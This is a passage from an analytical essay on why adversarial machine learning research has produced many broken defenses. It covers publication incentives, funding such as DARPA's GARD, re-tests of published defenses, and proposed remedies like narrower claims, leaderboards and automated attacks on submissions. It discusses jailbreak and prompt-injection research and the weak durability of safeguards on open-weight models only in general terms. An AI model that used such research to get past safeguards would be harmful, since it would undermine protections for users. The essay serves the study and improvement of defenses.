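A defense with a weak test probably takes little work to publish. A researcher can add a step to a standard network, run an attack from a free library and report a better score than the last paper. Machine learning conferences publish many papers of this kind on all sorts of subjects. A paper that breaks other people's defenses offers no new method, and it usually has to break several. Security reviewers are more used to looking for flaws, so they may find a demonstrated failure more convincing than a claim of protection.

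Machine learning conferences don't seem to have rejected defense papers unusually often. Akhtar and colleagues' count implies about 148 defense papers at machine learning venues over three years. If these were spread over nine conferences, each published about 16. With 50 to 100 defense submissions per conference, the acceptance rate would be 16% to 33%. The recent rates for all papers at CVPR and ICCV, between 22% and 26%, fall inside this range. The dates don't match exactly and the range is wide, so defense papers may still have had a modest advantage or disadvantage.

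Carlini's description of reviewers shows how high standards can lead to bad papers. In his view, reviewers required a defense to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. They rejected honest papers with narrower claims, and the papers that claimed to meet the standard were basically all wrong.

The incentive argument is therefore stronger if it doesn't assume that attacks always have the advantage. Researchers are rewarded for whichever result takes the least work to make convincing. That may be an attack at a security conference, or a defense with a good score at a machine learning conference. Schwinn and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute much of the lack of progress to a narrow focus on benchmark numbers.

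### Other explanations for the growth

Bad incentives could explain why so many papers taught the field so little, but there are other reasons why the number of papers grew. Each would leave somewhat different traces:

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General growth of machine learning | A steady share of computer science papers | The share rose, then fell |
| Importance of the threat | Work on the attacks that worry companies most | Only a partial match |
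| Funding and contests | Growth that follows the money | Growth began before the main program |
| Rewards for paper counts | Fast growth and few citations where such rewards are strong | India fits this pattern better than China |
| Incentives within the field | Many results that existing tests could have refuted | Re-tests found many |

General growth explains much of the surge, since other areas of AI also began growing quickly at about the same time. But it can't explain why the share of computer science papers about adversarial examples rose and then fell.

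It is harder to judge how much the importance of the threat explains the surge. The companies in the 2020 survey worried most about poisoning, yet evasion remained the largest topic at security conferences through 2021. Schulhoff writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that there were hardly any real-world cases of the classic attacks. Szegedy and colleagues' discovery was still scientifically important, even if no criminal ever used it. The later move toward jailbreaks and prompt injection fits this explanation, since those attacks threaten products that people use.

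The clearest example of targeted funding is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced the program in February of that year, about two years after the number of papers on the subject began to rise sharply. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, describes the field as already "rapidly proliferating". GARD was a response to this growth, though it may also have helped to sustain it.

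GARD's funding was also small compared with the number of papers. Georgia Tech, which led one team with Intel, received $1.3 million over the four-year program. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Carlini's list was growing by about 2,000 papers a year, so $10 million is about $5,000 per paper. Earlier budgets may have been larger, but even several times that amount could have paid for only a small part of the research. American output in adversarial machine learning also fell slightly between 2019 and 2024.

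The NIPS contest fits the timing of the growth better, since it took place in the year the growth began. But even if each of its 107 defense teams had written a paper, those papers would make up only about a tenth of Carlini's list in late 2019. The contest probably contributed more by supplying code and a standard task.

Some universities and governments tie pay, promotion or funding to the number of papers a researcher publishes. Such rewards might produce the fast growth and low citation counts seen in India. China's output also grew quickly, but its articles are almost as likely as American ones to be highly cited. These figures don't show what India or China rewards, and more researchers or more research money could produce the same growth. Rewards for paper counts would also raise output in every subject. They could favor adversarial examples only if papers on them were unusually easy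 to write, in which case the rewards would add to the existing incentive to write them.

The rise in paper counts since 2017 fits all five explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over another. The failed re-tests are more informative, because growth, funding and real importance don't by themselves explain why researchers missed problems that existing attacks would have revealed.

Progress may also be slow because the problem is hard. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini accepts that defenses are hard but thinks "That can't be all though." He compares them with encryption, where researchers took less than six years to reach AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect", while his own field kept publishing defenses "broken by undergrads". The comparison is a little unfair, because a cipher's designers can choose every part of it for security, while an image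 classifier must also identify what is in an image. Still, difficulty is a better explanation for the scarcity of good defenses than for the continued publication of bad ones.

### Two objections to Zhang

Zhang considers two reasons why the field might not need stronger incentives for defense research. One is that an attack-heavy literature may suit a young field, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and premature defenses may do more harm than good. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as one review did for attacks that reconstruct training data.

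Zhang reasonably replies that researchers have already spent years studying adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft, so another attack in those areas may be worth less than a better defense. Zhang's other reply, that the gap between attack and defense papers widened as the field matured, is weaker, because a wider gap doesn't mean a higher ratio. The objection may not apply to adversarial examples, since defense papers were probably already the majority at the leading conferences.

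The other objection is that enough defenses are published but too few are deployed. A defense can go unused because it slows a product down, costs too much or requires new hardware. Companies may also use good defenses that they never publish. One SoK paper on model theft reported that its researchers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" to several threats, which may only mean that companies had not disclosed any.

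Zhang concedes that this may be true in some areas, and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that private know-how doesn't give researchers a common body of knowledge to build on.

I think this is the stronger objection. FAR.AI's results for commercial models suggest that some of the best defensive work is happening inside companies. More of the usual defense papers wouldn't necessarily add to that work.

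### Remedies

Zhang doesn't propose specific changes, but other researchers have, and some of their remedies have had a trial.

The detailed advice on testing defenses that Carlini and many collaborators published in 2019 had a limited effect. In 2020 he and Tramèr broke the defenses in thirteen papers, most of which already included an adaptive attack. Researchers had learned that they should attack their own defenses, but they had no more incentive than before to break them.

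DARPA's GARD program tried to improve defenses mainly by sharing tools. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency as saying the field was growing "increasingly pessimistic" about defenses. In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed, datasets and other tools to encourage stronger defenses (DARPA, 2021). The release included deliberately simple defenses for practice, which may be the ones *AutoAdvExBench* later used to test AI systems. GARD also passed some of its work to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop quotes a DARPA official who called the program's defenses "state-of-the-art", but that doesn't show how well they work in military systems. On CIFAR-10, the scores of defenses trained without extra images barely rose after 2020.

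In 2020, Carlini proposed accepting defenses that make narrower claims. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify. They found that tests could easily make such safeguards look more durable than they were, and recommended limiting claims to well-defined threats.

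Researchers disagree about which narrow problems to choose. Gilmer and colleagues wanted security papers to start from a real system and a plausible attacker. They also suggested testing models on kinds of input changes withheld from training. Schwinn and colleagues favor simpler tasks that anyone can measure, such as testing one type of harm at a time on open models, with public leaderboards.

Leaderboards would make results easier to compare, but they could also recreate the old problem, because clear scores and open code made it so easy to write papers on small pixel changes. A leaderboard helps only if its test is strong enough that a better score means a better defense.

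Rando and colleagues try to keep the benefits of both approaches by asking researchers to state whether each paper studies a real threat or is meant to advance the science, so that reviewers can judge it by the appropriate standard. The rule is sensible and requires no extra resources, but it depends on the same overworked reviewers.

Another approach is to discourage routine attack papers. Writing for ICLR Blogposts, Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a race for slightly higher success rates, but that researchers still test models with an early automated attack instead of its slightly better successors. He wants new attack papers to reveal a new kind of weakness, preferably in a system that someone claims is secure. Colleagues replied that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work and that even minor papers can build a community. Rando largely agrees about the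 community, but thinks its members could learn as much by working on more promising problems.

None of this has changed Rando and colleagues' overall judgment. The ICML 2026 version of their paper has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The claim is too strong for commercial systems, given FAR.AI's results, but it is closer to the truth for published defenses.

AI systems may be the most practical way to relieve the shortage of reviewers. At the 2025 prices in *AutoAdvExBench*, running an automated attack on 300 submitted defenses would cost at most about $1,100. Conferences could require working code and run the attack before human reviewers see the paper. This would catch some of the worst failures and give researchers a reason to look for them before they submit. An expert would still need to examine any defense that passed, because the AI system might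 have missed an attack that works.
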